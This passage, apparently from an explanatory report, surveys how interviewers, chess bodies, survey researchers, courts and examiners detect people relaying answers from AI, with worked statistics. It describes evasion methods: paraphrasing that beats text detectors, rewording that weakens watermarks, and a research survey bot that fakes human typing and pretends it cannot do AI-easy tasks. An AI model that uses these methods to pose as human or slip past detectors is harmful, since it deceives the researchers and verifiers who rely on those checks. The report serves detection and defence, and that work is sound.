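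Even so, the gap doesn't show that custom questions are especially hard for people who cheat, because they may be harder for everyone. The 53% came mostly from LeetCode-style questions, and the experiment had no group of honest candidates answering custom ones. The company also excluded two custom interviews after finding that the questions were reworded versions of known problems. Mroczka gives a similar example, finding two birthday cards that add up to 18, which is a famous LeetCode problem with a story attached. Before the exclusions, the pass rate was slightly higher, at most 5 out of 14 (36%).

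None of the interviewers reported suspecting cheating, although the survey afterwards gave them several chances to raise concerns. They were confident in 72% of their decisions, and one thought so highly of a candidate that they suggested hiring the person as an interviewer. When candidates gave stilted answers because they didn't understand what ChatGPT had written, the interviewers blamed lack of practice, much as most people who met an echoborg looked for a human explanation.

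With 32 interviews and no detections, the true detection rate could have been as high as about 10%. The interviews had no video, so nobody could see a candidate reading. The interviewers had no reason to expect cheating, whereas many now look for it. On the other hand, the candidates found it hard to manage ChatGPT and the conversation at once, and current assistants handle much of this for the user. The result is good evidence about unwarned listeners in early 2024, but a poor guide to what a suspicious interviewer on video would notice today.

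### Whether new questions still help

Mroczka advised companies to switch to custom questions immediately. A new question stops candidates from preparing the exact answer. Someone who has already seen the question can work out an answer with an AI beforehand and needs no live assistance. In October 2024, Greg Yang, a co-founder of the AI company xAI, caught a candidate cheating and asked how people did it. According to Fortune (2024), the candidate said earlier applicants were posting the interview questions online.

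An unpublished question probably offers much less protection against a live assistant than it did in early 2024. One of Mroczka's sample custom questions gives the candidate a short chat log with a score for each message, and asks them to ignore the low scores and find the user in the middle of the rest. Nobody had published this puzzle, but it contains everything needed to solve it, and current models routinely write programs from new descriptions. Orosz reports that by September 2025, startups were already abandoning take-home tasks because AI tools did them so well.

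Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a current model. The closest newer test is *You Are Rejected!* (Fu and Shi, 2025), which had language models complete a standard questionnaire that technology companies widely use in hiring. The models' answers often differed from the company's reference answers. But disagreeing with an answer key isn't the same as failing to solve a problem, since the key may partly reflect one employer's preferences, which an honest applicant might not guess either.

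In the survey that Orosz reports, 58% of interviewers at the largest technology companies had changed their questions because of AI. Some wrote long descriptions with complicated set-ups, and others chose wording that made popular chatbots answer incorrectly. These tricks exploit the weaknesses of particular models, so they stop working as the models improve, as challenges for deepfakes do. One interviewer at Meta said varying a popular question often caught cheats off guard, "at least, for now". Long and deliberately confusing questions are also harder for honest candidates, who have to read them without an AI.

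### Asking candidates to explain themselves

Other methods work even when the AI's answer is correct, because they test whether the candidate understands it. Interviewers ask why the candidate chose one approach over another, what a particular line of code does, or what would happen without it. Someone who worked out the solution has usually considered and rejected alternatives and can talk about them, but a candidate who just read it from a screen may not understand it well enough to answer.

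*The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) recommends interviewing students about the code they hand in, and reports that those who cheated usually admit it when asked pointed questions. SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals, cites the testing company Testlify's observation that some candidates do very well on an assessment and then badly on questions about their own answers. Neither source gives a detection rate or the share of honest people who also failed to explain their work.

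These questions reveal less when the candidate has a live assistant than they do in a classroom, because the assistant receives them too and can explain a line of code as easily as write it. The candidate still has to relay several answers in a row, each depending on the last, which is harder than reading out one. It is unknown how much harder this is with a good assistant and some practice.

In the interviewing.io experiment, for example, one candidate gave a perfect solution but floundered when explaining its time complexity (how running time grows with input size). ChatGPT had supplied an incorrect figure. The interviewer was confused but didn't suspect cheating. This may not matter much for a hiring decision, because the interviewer can mark down a poor explanation without knowing its cause. The main advantage of follow-up questions is that they don't require an accusation and are useful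 even when they don't identify a relay.

**Changing the problem.** An interviewer can add a condition once the candidate has finished, such as a data set too large for the computer's memory. The closest evidence comes from modifying the questions in advance, which lowered the pass rate only from 73% to 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even with the ChatGPT of early 2024. One candidate found that a follow-up took much more prompting, but an assistant that listens to the conversation doesn't need the candidate to write a prompt.

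**Asking about past work.** Dominick Prevete, a recruiter whom Rumage interviewed, asks machine learning engineers to describe a model they put into use and the first thing that went wrong. He expects real engineers to tell "war stories" and an AI to describe a project that went perfectly. The question may catch a careless candidate, but a candidate can also ask the model to make up a failure. In the Finnish chat experiment, judges who looked for signs of a personal life did only slightly better than guessing. Questions about the past are more useful when the interviewer can check the answers with a former colleague.

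**Acting out a task.** Marshall Scabet, who runs a recruitment firm for sales staff, grew suspicious of a candidate's polished answers and asked her to role-play handling a customer's objections. She did badly, and he concluded that she had been using AI and lacked the experience she claimed. The role-play was good evidence that she couldn't handle objections that day, but weaker evidence that she had used AI, since people can exaggerate their experience without it.

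Some interviewers repeat a question later in the interview, expecting an AI to answer differently. But an assistant that keeps a transcript can repeat its earlier answer, and honest candidates often rephrase theirs or think of a better one.

Asking questions quickly leaves candidates no time to type a prompt, but current assistants don't need a typed prompt, and a relayed answer can begin about a second after the question. A fast pace also puts pressure on anyone who thinks or speaks slowly.

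**Setting traps.** Vijayvergiya suggests asking about a technology that doesn't exist, expecting an AI to invent an answer and an unaided candidate to admit ignorance. But models can also reply that they don't recognize the technology, and a nervous candidate may bluff. No published test shows how often any of these last three methods catches someone relaying an AI or wrongly flags an honest candidate.

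### Watching the eyes and the rhythm

Interviewers also watch for eyes that move along lines of text and for a pause before every answer. Vijayvergiya describes a more specific sign, a delay of three to five seconds that stays the same whether the question is easy or hard. This is better than looking for slow answers because it doesn't penalise honest candidates who are habitually slow. Suppose an honest candidate takes 1.5 seconds to answer easy questions and 4.5 seconds to answer hard ones, while someone relaying an AI takes 4 seconds for both. The difference between easy and hard questions is 3 seconds for the honest candidate and zero for the one relaying an AI. If the honest candidate took a second longer on every question, the difference would still be 3 seconds.

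Candidates can avoid showing this sign by answering the easy questions themselves and waiting for the AI only on the hard ones, because their delays then follow the same pattern as an honest candidate's. Vijayvergiya presents no measurements of this sign on its own, so its error rates are unknown.

A candidate's eye movements may suggest that they are reading, but they are weaker evidence that an AI wrote the text, since the candidate may have their own notes or the job description open. One interviewer reportedly asked a candidate to close their eyes, which would stop someone from reading but not from listening to an earpiece.

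Interviewers' general skill at spotting dishonesty may not be enough to catch a candidate relaying an AI. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* describes people's accuracy at detecting deceptive self-presentation as limited, and the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?* reports that AI rating systems couldn't tell when candidates were exaggerating. Both findings concern exaggeration, though, and someone relaying an AI might give themselves away differently.

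### Honest candidates who look suspicious

Job interviews already make people nervous, and Romaniuk cites experiments in which being watched during live coding substantially increased stress and reduced technical performance. A candidate who wrote their own solution may therefore fail to explain it because someone is watching.

Some candidates show the supposed signs of cheating because of a disability. A deaf candidate who reads live captions must wait for the text and then move their eyes along it, as someone reading a script would. People who stammer may pause or use fillers before a difficult word. Test Partnership, a company that sells recruitment tests, warns that many neurodivergent people look away or pause while thinking, so judging candidates by these signs could amount to discrimination.

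People interviewing in a second language may need longer to understand the question and phrase the answer. They may also speak more formally because they learned the language from books. In the earlier invented example, a threshold of 3.25 seconds wrongly flagged 31% of honest answers. If second-language speakers took one second longer on average, with the same spread, the same threshold would wrongly flag 57% of their honest answers.

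None of the interview studies measures how often recruiters accuse honest people of relaying an AI. Cawley reports that 90% of recruiters admitted rejecting real candidates, but they may have been judging written applications. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) gives an almost identical figure of 89% for employers in Britain and Ireland, and that figure concerns applications that seemed fake or AI-generated. Greenhouse, a hiring software company, ran the survey, and the respondents were guessing, since employers rarely learn whether a rejected applicant was real.

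More than half of the employers Greenhouse surveyed had added an extra interview with a human, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *Is That Applicant Real?* (2026). That slows hiring but gives a candidate under suspicion another chance. Automating more of the process may have the opposite effect. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little*, Sakib, Rayasam and Dey (2026) studied about 18,000 Reddit posts and comments on AI-run interviews and interviewed 17 people. Some applicants had found ways around the system because they thought it was unfair, and neurodivergent applicants described feeling excluded.

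Interviewers can limit the harm by planning follow-up questions in advance and asking every candidate the same ones. Romaniuk cites reviews showing that standardised interviews can be more reliable and make candidates easier to compare. If only candidates who seem suspicious get the harder questions, they face a different test, and slow speakers will face it more often. Orosz reports that Meta now requires interviewers to record whether they suspect cheating and to give their reasons. Others can check a written reason, but being asked about every candidate may make interviewers more suspicious.

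If the interviewer mentions behavior that seems suspicious, the candidate can often explain it. For example, someone who keeps looking to the left may have a second monitor there, or may be reading notes that the employer allows.

### Letting candidates use AI

Employers can avoid much of this problem by allowing AI and judging how candidates use it. Shopify, the e-commerce company, lets engineering candidates use any tool they like. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Orosz that candidates who refuse an AI assistant "usually get creamed by someone who uses one". He asks candidates whether the AI's code is any good and what is wrong with it. He counts it against candidates when they keep asking the AI to fix a mistake they could correct by changing one character. He wants engineers to rely on AI for 90% to 95% of the work and to step in for the rest.

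Canva, the design software company, also allows AI. In these interviews, candidates typically share their screens and work on a larger task than they could finish without AI. The interviewer can see what they ask the AI to do, whether they test the result, and whether they notice its mistakes. Linear, another software company, pays candidates to work with the team for a few days. This shows much more about how a candidate works, but many applicants can't take several days off from their jobs.

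Some employers worry that if they allow AI in interviews, unqualified people will get through by letting it do everything. Some engineers fear that colleagues who learned to program with AI won't be able to fix its errors. Even Cursor, which makes an AI coding assistant, doesn't allow AI in its own interviews, according to Rumage. That ban can be consistent with its business, because a company may want to know how well people understand code before it gives them a tool that writes it.

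Candidates with access to better or more expensive tools may also have an advantage. An employer can reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same assistant, though people who already know that assistant will still do better.

An employer that allows AI in an interview but wants the candidate's own judgement still needs to verify the source of the candidate's words. A second, hidden AI could answer Thawar's question, "Is this good code?", because current models can both write and review code. The candidate could then read out the review as their own.

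There is also little evidence that these interviews select better engineers. Romaniuk notes that older research ranked work samples among the best predictors of job performance, but later corrections changed the estimates substantially, and those studies were mostly about people working without AI. Romaniuk's proposal to build assessments from the job's tasks still needs testing.

When people will use AI on the job, allowing it in the interview is still the most sensible choice. The employer sees something closer to how candidates would work, and honest candidates no longer compete against people who secretly break a ban. These reasons don't apply to questions about what someone has done or why they want the position, because AI can make those answers sound better even when they aren't true.

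### Applicants with a false identity

Some applicants instead hide that the person in the interview is not the person who will do the work. An applicant may pay a more skilled friend to attend, or use a face swap to match someone else's documents. These applicants, like the North Korean workers who applied to Amazon, may also use AI to answer questions, but catching them depends on finding out who they are.

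Employers can check an applicant's identity document during the interview, compare the applicant's face with that of the person who starts work, and contact former employers through numbers they find themselves. Cisco and Greenhouse have partnered with the identity verification company Clear to do some of this checking. These checks don't reveal an AI interview assistant. Follow-up questions about reasoning can help reveal one, but if a skilled engineer sits the interview for someone else, they make the applicant look better because the engineer understands every answer.

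## Inferring outside help from the answers: chess, text and typing

A verifier can also study the answers and judge whether this person would have produced them alone. The longest experience with this comes from chess, where for decades some players have secretly relayed a program's moves. A free program on a phone plays better than the world champion.

### Counting matches with the engine

A chess program, or *engine*, ranks the possible moves in a position. Good players often find its first choice unaided, so one matching move is weak evidence of outside help. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tests whether a player matches the engine more often than someone of that strength would be expected to.

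Chess players have ratings based on past results, from about 1400 for a club player to 2800 for the world's best. Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, writes that a player rated near 2100 picks the engine's first choice in about 50 of 100 moves. The expected share rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800.

Take an invented player with an expected share of 55%, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 2400. In 200 positions, the player should match the engine about 110 times but does so 140 times (70%). The z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

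z = (140 − 110) / √(200 × 0.55 × 0.45) = 30 / 7.04 = 4.3

Among 100,000 honest players, about one would score that high by chance.

Regan's full test is more precise because it gives every position its own probability. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, set out the formula:

z = (matches − Σ*r*ᵢ) / √Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the chance that a player of this skill finds the engine's first choice in position *i*. It depends on how much better that move is than the alternatives. If only one move saves the queen, nearly everyone finds that move. Suppose the invented player had an 85% chance in half of the positions and 25% in the rest. The expected total is still 110, but the standard deviation falls to 5.6 and z rises to 5.3.

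The full test takes hours of computing per game, so Regan first runs a quick screening test that uses only broad averages. Screening scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. An honest player has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of scoring 70 or more, and prize events run by FIDE, the international chess federation, produce nearly 100,000 player results a year, so about three honest players should reach 70 every year. In 2023, one player rated in the 1400s had a screening score of 75 but won only 4 points out of 9. The full test usually clears players with high screening scores by showing that their positions were more clear-cut than usual.

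### Why the threshold is higher in person

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) accept only Regan's method. A player whose z-score exceeds 4.25 online or 5.00 in person is presumed to have cheated and must rebut that presumption. The in-person threshold is higher because cheating is much rarer there. *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, a set of slides on Regan's method, estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, compared with 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 online.

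The same score therefore means very different things in the two settings. The table multiplies the prior odds in the usual way, and assumes that every cheat would score at least this high:

| z-score | Honest players who score this high | Odds if 1 in 10,000 cheats | Odds if 1 in 50 cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.54 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 to 1 that the player is honest | 100 to 1 that the player cheated |
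| 4.25 | 1 in 94,000 | 9 to 1 that the player cheated | 1,900 to 1 that the player cheated |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 350 to 1 that the player cheated | 71,000 to 1 that the player cheated |

The assumption that every cheat reaches the score is generous. If only one in ten does, the odds of cheating are ten times lower. FIDE gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 for a score of 4.25 online.

### A few moves at the right moment

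A player who copies every move from an engine is easy to catch, but a strong player may need help only once or twice in a game. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two copies of an engine play each other at the level of a club player and let a much stronger engine choose a few moves for one side. Without help, that side averaged 0.51 points per game (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw). One well-timed move raised the average to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. One move at a random moment made no real difference.

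People are worse than engines at winning from a good position, so Keren estimates that one move would bring a human player about 0.63. That is still a large advantage, but the move hardly affects the z-score. Suppose the invented player faces 40 relevant positions per game and takes one engine move per game. This adds at most five matches in 200 positions, which raises z by about 0.7. At that rate, z would reach 4.25 only after about 180 games, or about 45 with two engine moves per game.

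Turk and Polson identify another weakness in the formula, which adds up the matches without regard to where they occurred. A cheat could keep the total normal by using the engine in the hardest positions and playing slightly worse in the easy ones. They propose a test that also uses the order of the moves to check whether a player's accuracy rises just after the position becomes difficult, when an honest player's accuracy should fall.

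Their test also deals with repeated checks of the same player, which normally make a false alarm more likely. Each game yields a factor, below 1 if the game looks ordinary and above 1 if it looks strange, and the test multiplies these factors together. For an honest player, the factor averages at most 1, so by Ville's inequality the running product has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often anyone checks it.

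In simulated matches of up to 60 games, the test flagged none of 400 honest players. It caught 98% of players with heavy assistance, typically after 14 games, and 46% of players with moderate assistance, but almost none with light assistance. Turk and Polson generated these games from a formula in which assisted players move well just after a hard position, so they built in the pattern the test detects. Real cheats may not show this pattern, and some honest players may also move well after hard positions, for instance because they concentrate harder when the position gets complicated.

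### Evidence besides the statistics

FIDE needs a z-score of 5 when it has no other evidence, but a score of 2.50 can support a case that has some. About 1 honest player in 160 would score 2.50 or higher. Under its regulations, FIDE dismisses a complaint that rests only on someone playing better than their rating.

The statistics can also persuade a player to confess. TIME reports that the grandmaster Igors Rausis did so in 2019 after seeing Regan's data.

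The case against Kirill Shevchenko, another grandmaster, relied on physical evidence. According to ChessBase's *FIDE announces final decision on Shevchenko's case* (2025), two opponents at the 2024 Spanish Team Championship complained about his behaviour. He kept leaving the board for long visits to the same toilet cubicle, then returning to play several quick moves. Someone found a phone in the toilets with a note in his handwriting, and a second phone turned up in the same cubicle. Shevchenko denied wrongdoing. FIDE's appeal chamber revoked his title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended.

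The organisers excluded him after only two games, which would have provided little data for a statistical test. Over 80 positions, a player expected to match the engine 55% of the time would have to match it about 83% of the time to reach a z-score of 5.

Chess.com, the largest online chess platform, closes about 100,000 accounts a month for cheating. Software closes 90% of them without human review, according to *Titled Review Process Explained* by Kassa Korley, an adviser to the company. Players with titles such as grandmaster get more scrutiny because they can play extremely well unaided. Eight analysts handle their cases, and a single dissenting vote keeps the account open. In March 2026 the company closed 130,000 accounts, including 18 held by titled players, according to its *Fair Play Update* (2026).

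Chess.com has also published figures that show how little an unusually good result proves. In *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, the company looked at a year of its weekly tournament for titled players and identified 674 who had done better than expected at least once. It eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of them (about 24 players) for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the other 3,666 (about 26 players). More than half of the closed accounts therefore belonged to players whose results had never stood out. Some of the players who kept their accounts may have cheated.

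The false positive rate of Chess.com's account closures is unknown. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that the company closed about 314,000 accounts over three months in early 2025, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or about 56. So few successful appeals might mean that its software is very accurate, but the company was judging its own decisions. It now also monitors players in prize events through cameras and their computers. Korley's *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* describes six closures based on what staff saw through this monitoring, and none of them needed a statistical argument.

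### Accusations from homemade statistics

In July 2026, FIDE banned the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, for the way he had publicly linked other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky, to cheating. FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) records the complaint that Kramnik relied on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. The experts FIDE's Fair Play Commission consulted called accuracy scores and performance ratings unreliable as proof of misconduct. They found the winning streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, whom Kramnik had also singled out, consistent with normal play. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's games in the weekly tournament.

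Winning streaks mislead because people notice them afterwards. Someone who wins 90% of their games against weaker opponents has less than a 1% chance of winning the next 45 in a row. But over 10,000 online games, that player should have about nine winning streaks of 45 or more.

Kramnik argued that he had only published accurate statistics and asked for an investigation. *Chess federation suspends former world champion* (Brown, 2026) reports that he planned to appeal. The chamber did not rule on whether his method works, partly because he hadn't fully disclosed it. The accusations harmed the accused players whether or not it works. Navara told FIDE that they had caused him panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Naroditsky said in his last livestream that whenever he started doing well, he felt people assumed the worst.

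### What AI-text detectors measure

AI-text detectors also compare an answer with what a program would have produced, but they usually have no skill rating for the writer and no information about which program to compare with.

One approach measures how predictable the text is. A language model can assign a probability to each word given the words before it. A common summary of these probabilities is *perplexity*:

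perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n)

If a language model gives each word in a text a 1 in 20 chance of coming next, the text's perplexity is 20. Chatbots favour probable words, so their text tends to have a low perplexity. The other main approach is to train a classifier on many examples of human and AI writing.

People who write in a second language also tend to use common words and simple constructions. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*, gave seven detectors 91 essays written for an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-written, though they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the share flagged fell to about 12%.

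The best detectors have improved much since then. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial products and found that one, Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives, even on passages of under 50 words. But results vary with the detector and the material. Ramos summarises another 2025 study, by Fiedler and Döpke, in which university lecturers and AI detectors both did only slightly better than chance on excerpts in the style of German theses.

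Both studies used finished pieces of writing. Nobody seems to have published error rates for short answers in live speech or chat. These are probably harder to classify, because each word adds only a little evidence. If the words contribute independently, d′ grows with the square root of the length. A detector with a d′ of 4 on 400 words would have a d′ of 1 on 25 words, and its AUC would fall from 0.998 to 0.76.

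Paraphrasing weakens the evidence further. In *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues used a program to reword AI text, which cut one detector's detection rate from 70% to 5% at a 1% false positive rate. Paraphrasing is less of a problem for the newest detectors. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well on AI text that software had rewritten to sound human.

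People who relay an AI's answers aloud paraphrase them without trying. They drop the longer phrases, add their own fillers and restart sentences, and the verifier's transcription software supplies the punctuation. Mainly the content survives, such as the choice of examples and the order of the points, and another person could have made the same choices. A text detector cannot detect help that consists of a one-word hint.

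### Watermarks

A company that runs a chatbot can make its text easier to recognise by adding a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a simple version:

1. Before choosing each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide its vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list.
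2. It makes the green tokens somewhat more likely.
3. A detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens in a text.

With lists of equal size, about half of the tokens in ordinary writing will be green. If 140 of 200 tokens are green, the detector can calculate a z-score as Regan does for chess moves:

z = (140 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5.7

The chance of this in unmarked text is less than 1 in 100 million. People don't match a secret key by accident, so a watermark also avoids most of the bias against second-language writers.

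The same watermark is much harder to detect in a short answer. If 21 of 30 tokens are green, again 70%, z is only 2.2. Rewording also makes it harder to detect, because each list depends on the previous token, so changing one word can change whether the next is green. If rewording brings the 200-token text down to 60% green, z falls to 2.8.

A watermark also identifies only text from programs that add it, and only to someone who has the detector. Google marks the text of its Gemini models with a related method called SynthID. Anyone can run an openly available model without a watermark, so you can't tell from a missing watermark whether a person or an AI wrote an answer.

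### Composing and copying at a keyboard

When people type their answers, the verifier can record how they type as well as what they write. Someone who is composing stops to think, deletes half a sentence, and goes back to change an earlier line. Someone copying from another screen types more steadily and mostly moves forward. The simplest sign of copying is a whole paragraph appearing at once, because the person must have pasted it.

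Kundu, Mehta and colleagues recorded people's keystrokes during writing tasks done with and without generative AI, then trained a neural network to tell the two apart (*Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs*, 2024). Its accuracy was 75% to 86% when the conditions matched those it was trained on. Under other conditions, accuracy ranged from 52% to 81%, and the low end is hardly better than guessing.

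Those figures don't show how well such software works against people who try to defeat it. *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection* (2026) criticises earlier work for comparing human composition with AI text that nobody had typed. A student who types out a chatbot's draft by hand produces real human keystrokes, and the paper reports that the timing of composing and copying differs by about 1.28 standard deviations.

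Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 1.28 gives an AUC of 0.82. A threshold that flags 5% of honest writers would catch about 36% of copiers, and one that flags 1% would catch about 15%. These figures apply only to keystroke rhythm. Software that also tracks deletions and rewriting has more evidence, though a copier who knows about it can make some edits on purpose. Honest writers may also look like copiers, for example when they type up a handwritten draft.

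### Surveys and paid research tasks

Social scientists face this problem on a large scale because they pay thousands of strangers to answer questions online. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and summarising is an especially tempting task to hand to a chatbot.

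A worker who pastes in a chatbot's summary is relaying an AI, but a program can now also complete a survey with no person involved. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one for *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). He gave it a persona with an age, education and income, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions that catch people who answer without reading.

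Westwood's program also imitated human behaviour. It waited for as long as its persona would need to read each page, moved the mouse, and typed its answers one key at a time with mistakes and corrections. Some researchers try to detect programs by including tasks that are easy for an AI but nearly impossible for a person. Westwood's program usually responded as if it couldn't do them.

Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human participant might earn $1.50. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. This is plausible, since a one-point lead among 1,500 people is only 15 responses.

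Companies that recruit survey participants increasingly check more than the answers. Prolific, for example, verifies participants' identity documents and offers researchers software that looks at how people behave while they fill in a survey. Like personhood credentials, identity checks can't stop a verified participant from asking a chatbot what to write, and the behavioural checks must also detect programs like Westwood's. There seem to be no independent figures for how many AI answers these measures catch or how many honest participants they reject.

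Unlike interviewers, researchers rarely need to know whether a particular person cheated. They can ask a smaller group the same questions in person and compare the averages. A difference can reveal a problem with the online sample, though it could also come from the kinds of people who join online panels.

### Programming contests

Competitive programming is closer to chess. Contestants on Codeforces, the largest platform, are rated in much the same way as chess players, and most platforms forbid AI during a contest. For *FAIR* (2026), Pan, Gao and colleagues interviewed 37 contestants, coaches, problem setters and platform staff and surveyed another 207 contestants. They drew on chess for their proposals, which include live checks for AI use, reports from other contestants, and comparisons of online results with those from supervised contests.

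Programming contests provide much weaker statistical evidence of outside help than chess does. A typical Codeforces round has about five problems, and a contestant gets credit only for a complete solution. An honest contestant with a 60% chance of solving each problem would solve all five in 8% of rounds. The content of a solution is also weaker evidence than a chess move, because many different programs can solve the same problem and strong contestants often arrive at the same standard method.

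### Why a conversation is harder than chess

An interviewer who wanted to copy Regan's method would need the equivalent of a chess rating. Suppose the interviewer asks ten technical questions and expects a candidate to answer six well. If the candidate answers nine well, the z-score is 1.9. In chess, the expectation is based on hundreds of past results, but here it came from a résumé and a guess. If the candidate is better than the résumé suggests and should have answered 7.5 well on average, z falls to 1.1.

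The interviewer would also need to know what the AI would have said. In chess, strong engines tend to choose the same move when one is clearly best, and investigators can run the engines themselves. A chatbot can answer the same question in many ways, depending on the model, the instructions and chance. Its answer may also make the same points as a good answer from an expert, so a match is as much a sign of a good answer as of outside help.

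Finally, the interviewer would need far more answers. A chess player makes about 40 relevant decisions in each game and may play hundreds of games a year, all under the same rules. A candidate who is expected to answer 60% of questions well but actually answers 90% well would need to face about 48 questions to reach FIDE's online threshold of 4.25. The questions would all have to be independent and of known difficulty, which follow-up questions about a single project are not.

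As with response times, comparing people with their own past performance works only if they had no help then. Someone who has used an engine since their first online game has a rating that already includes the engine's strength, so their later moves won't look surprising. A candidate's portfolio or a student's earlier essays present the same problem if an AI helped with them. Pan and colleagues' proposal to compare online results with supervised ones avoids this problem, because the verifier has at least one set of answers that the person is known to have produced alone.

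## Supervised rooms, controlled devices and meeting in person

A verifier who wants to be certain that a person answered alone can block communication between the speaker and any AI instead of looking for signs of help. The question has to reach the AI and the AI's words have to get back to the speaker, so blocking either step is enough. The verifier then doesn't have to interpret pauses or unusually good answers, so slow speakers and nervous candidates are less likely to be wrongly suspected. But honest people also have to travel, submit to a search or allow a camera in their home.

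### Five levels of control

| Level of control | What it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Full-screen sharing | Ordinary windows on the shared screen | Hidden overlays, a second device, an earpiece, smart glasses |
| Locked-down software | Other programs on the same computer | A second device, an earpiece, smart glasses, a helper in the room |
| Remote proctoring | Whatever the camera and microphone pick up | Anything out of view, an earpiece, smart glasses |
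| Supervised test centre | The candidate's own computer, network and desk | Small devices that the candidate wears or carries |
| Device searches and signal control | Phones, wearables and contact with the outside | Anything the search misses, and whatever the candidate has memorised |

If a candidate shares the full screen rather than a single window, the interviewer can see a chatbot open beside the coding task. But the interviewer sees only the image the candidate's computer sends, and the makers of several AI interview assistants advertise that their software does not appear in it.

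Lockdown software, usually a special browser, blocks other programs and stops the candidate from switching windows or pasting text until the test ends. It controls only one computer, which normally belongs to the candidate.

In remote proctoring, a person or program monitors the candidate through a webcam and microphone. The candidate may have to show an identity document and pan the camera around the room before starting. During the test, the camera typically shows only a face and part of a desk, and a proctor can't easily tell from a small video whether the candidate's glasses contain a display.

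In a test centre, the examiner provides the computer and staff can walk behind the candidate. An employer who interviews in person gets much of the same control, especially if the candidate works on the company's laptop.

At the strictest level, staff inspect glasses, ears and pockets before the test, and may shield the room against radio signals. Shielding stops a phone from reaching an AI on a distant server, but it doesn't stop a candidate from using an AI that runs inside the room. The whispering assistant LlamaPIE, for example, ran on a computer that would fit in a bag. The search therefore matters more than the shielding. Staff also have to control the places candidates go during breaks. The case against the chess grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko involved phones in a toilet.

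The table ranks the measures by which paths they close, because nobody seems to have measured how many relays get through at each level.

### A coached witness in a watched room

The judge and opposing counsel could clearly see Laimonas Jakstys, the witness in smart glasses, but nobody had checked what he was wearing. Clyde & Co's *The risks posed by smart gadgets to the integrity of oral evidence* (2026) reports that his pauses made the opposing barrister suspicious. The pauses were weak evidence because an interpreter had to translate every question before he could answer.

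The devices provided much stronger evidence. Legal Futures reports that the glasses connected to his phone when counsel switched them on after the first day's hearing. The phone's call log showed repeated calls to a contact saved as "abra kadabra", the last of them minutes before he entered the witness box. Jakstys said the contact was a taxi driver. Two days after finishing that part of his evidence, he told the court that someone had robbed him of both his phones. The judge rejected his evidence entirely and found for the other side.

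Opposing counsel argued that the coach was the only person following the hearing by video link. The judge had the link switched off but didn't need to decide who the coach was. A coach can easily hear the questions in a public or remote hearing, so a court that wants to stop coaching has to concentrate on keeping the coach's replies from reaching the witness.

Saara Idelbi, a barrister who commented on the case, expects the next coach to be an AI. She pointed out that text on a lens or sound from an earbud might not cause the interference that exposed Jakstys. Courts could collect phones and smart glasses before a witness testifies, so that detection doesn't depend on such luck.

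### Smart glasses in exam halls

Examiners have banned phones for years, and candidates hand them in at the door. Glasses are harder to ban because many people can't read the exam paper without them. The News International's *Smart glasses could drive next wave of exam cheating, UK watchdog warns* (2026) reports that cheating with devices is already the most common form of student cheating in England's exams. Ian Bauckham, who heads the exams regulator Ofqual, warned that wearable technology creates problems that traditional invigilation was never designed to handle.

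Some authorities now punish candidates for having a device, even without proof that they used it. In South Korea, wearing smart glasses to the university entrance exam could lead to criminal charges and a three-year ban from retaking it, according to Times Higher Education's *South Korea vows to prosecute students using AI glasses in exams* (2026). Global Times' *Guangdong university punishes students for using smart glasses to cheat in exams* (2026) reports that South China Agricultural University disciplined several students that year for bringing smart glasses and other electronics into exam rooms, and that students there must go through checks before entering.

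A rule against possessing a device makes a violation much easier to prove, because an invigilator has to find a camera or display in a pair of glasses but doesn't have to work out where an answer came from. The rule also applies to someone who forgot to change into ordinary glasses, so candidates need a clear warning and a chance to hand the device in. Inspection will get harder as smart glasses come to look like ordinary ones. Jung (2026), in *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble to update exam*, describes Korean universities revising their rules after a string of cases.

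### Examiners who ended most remote tests

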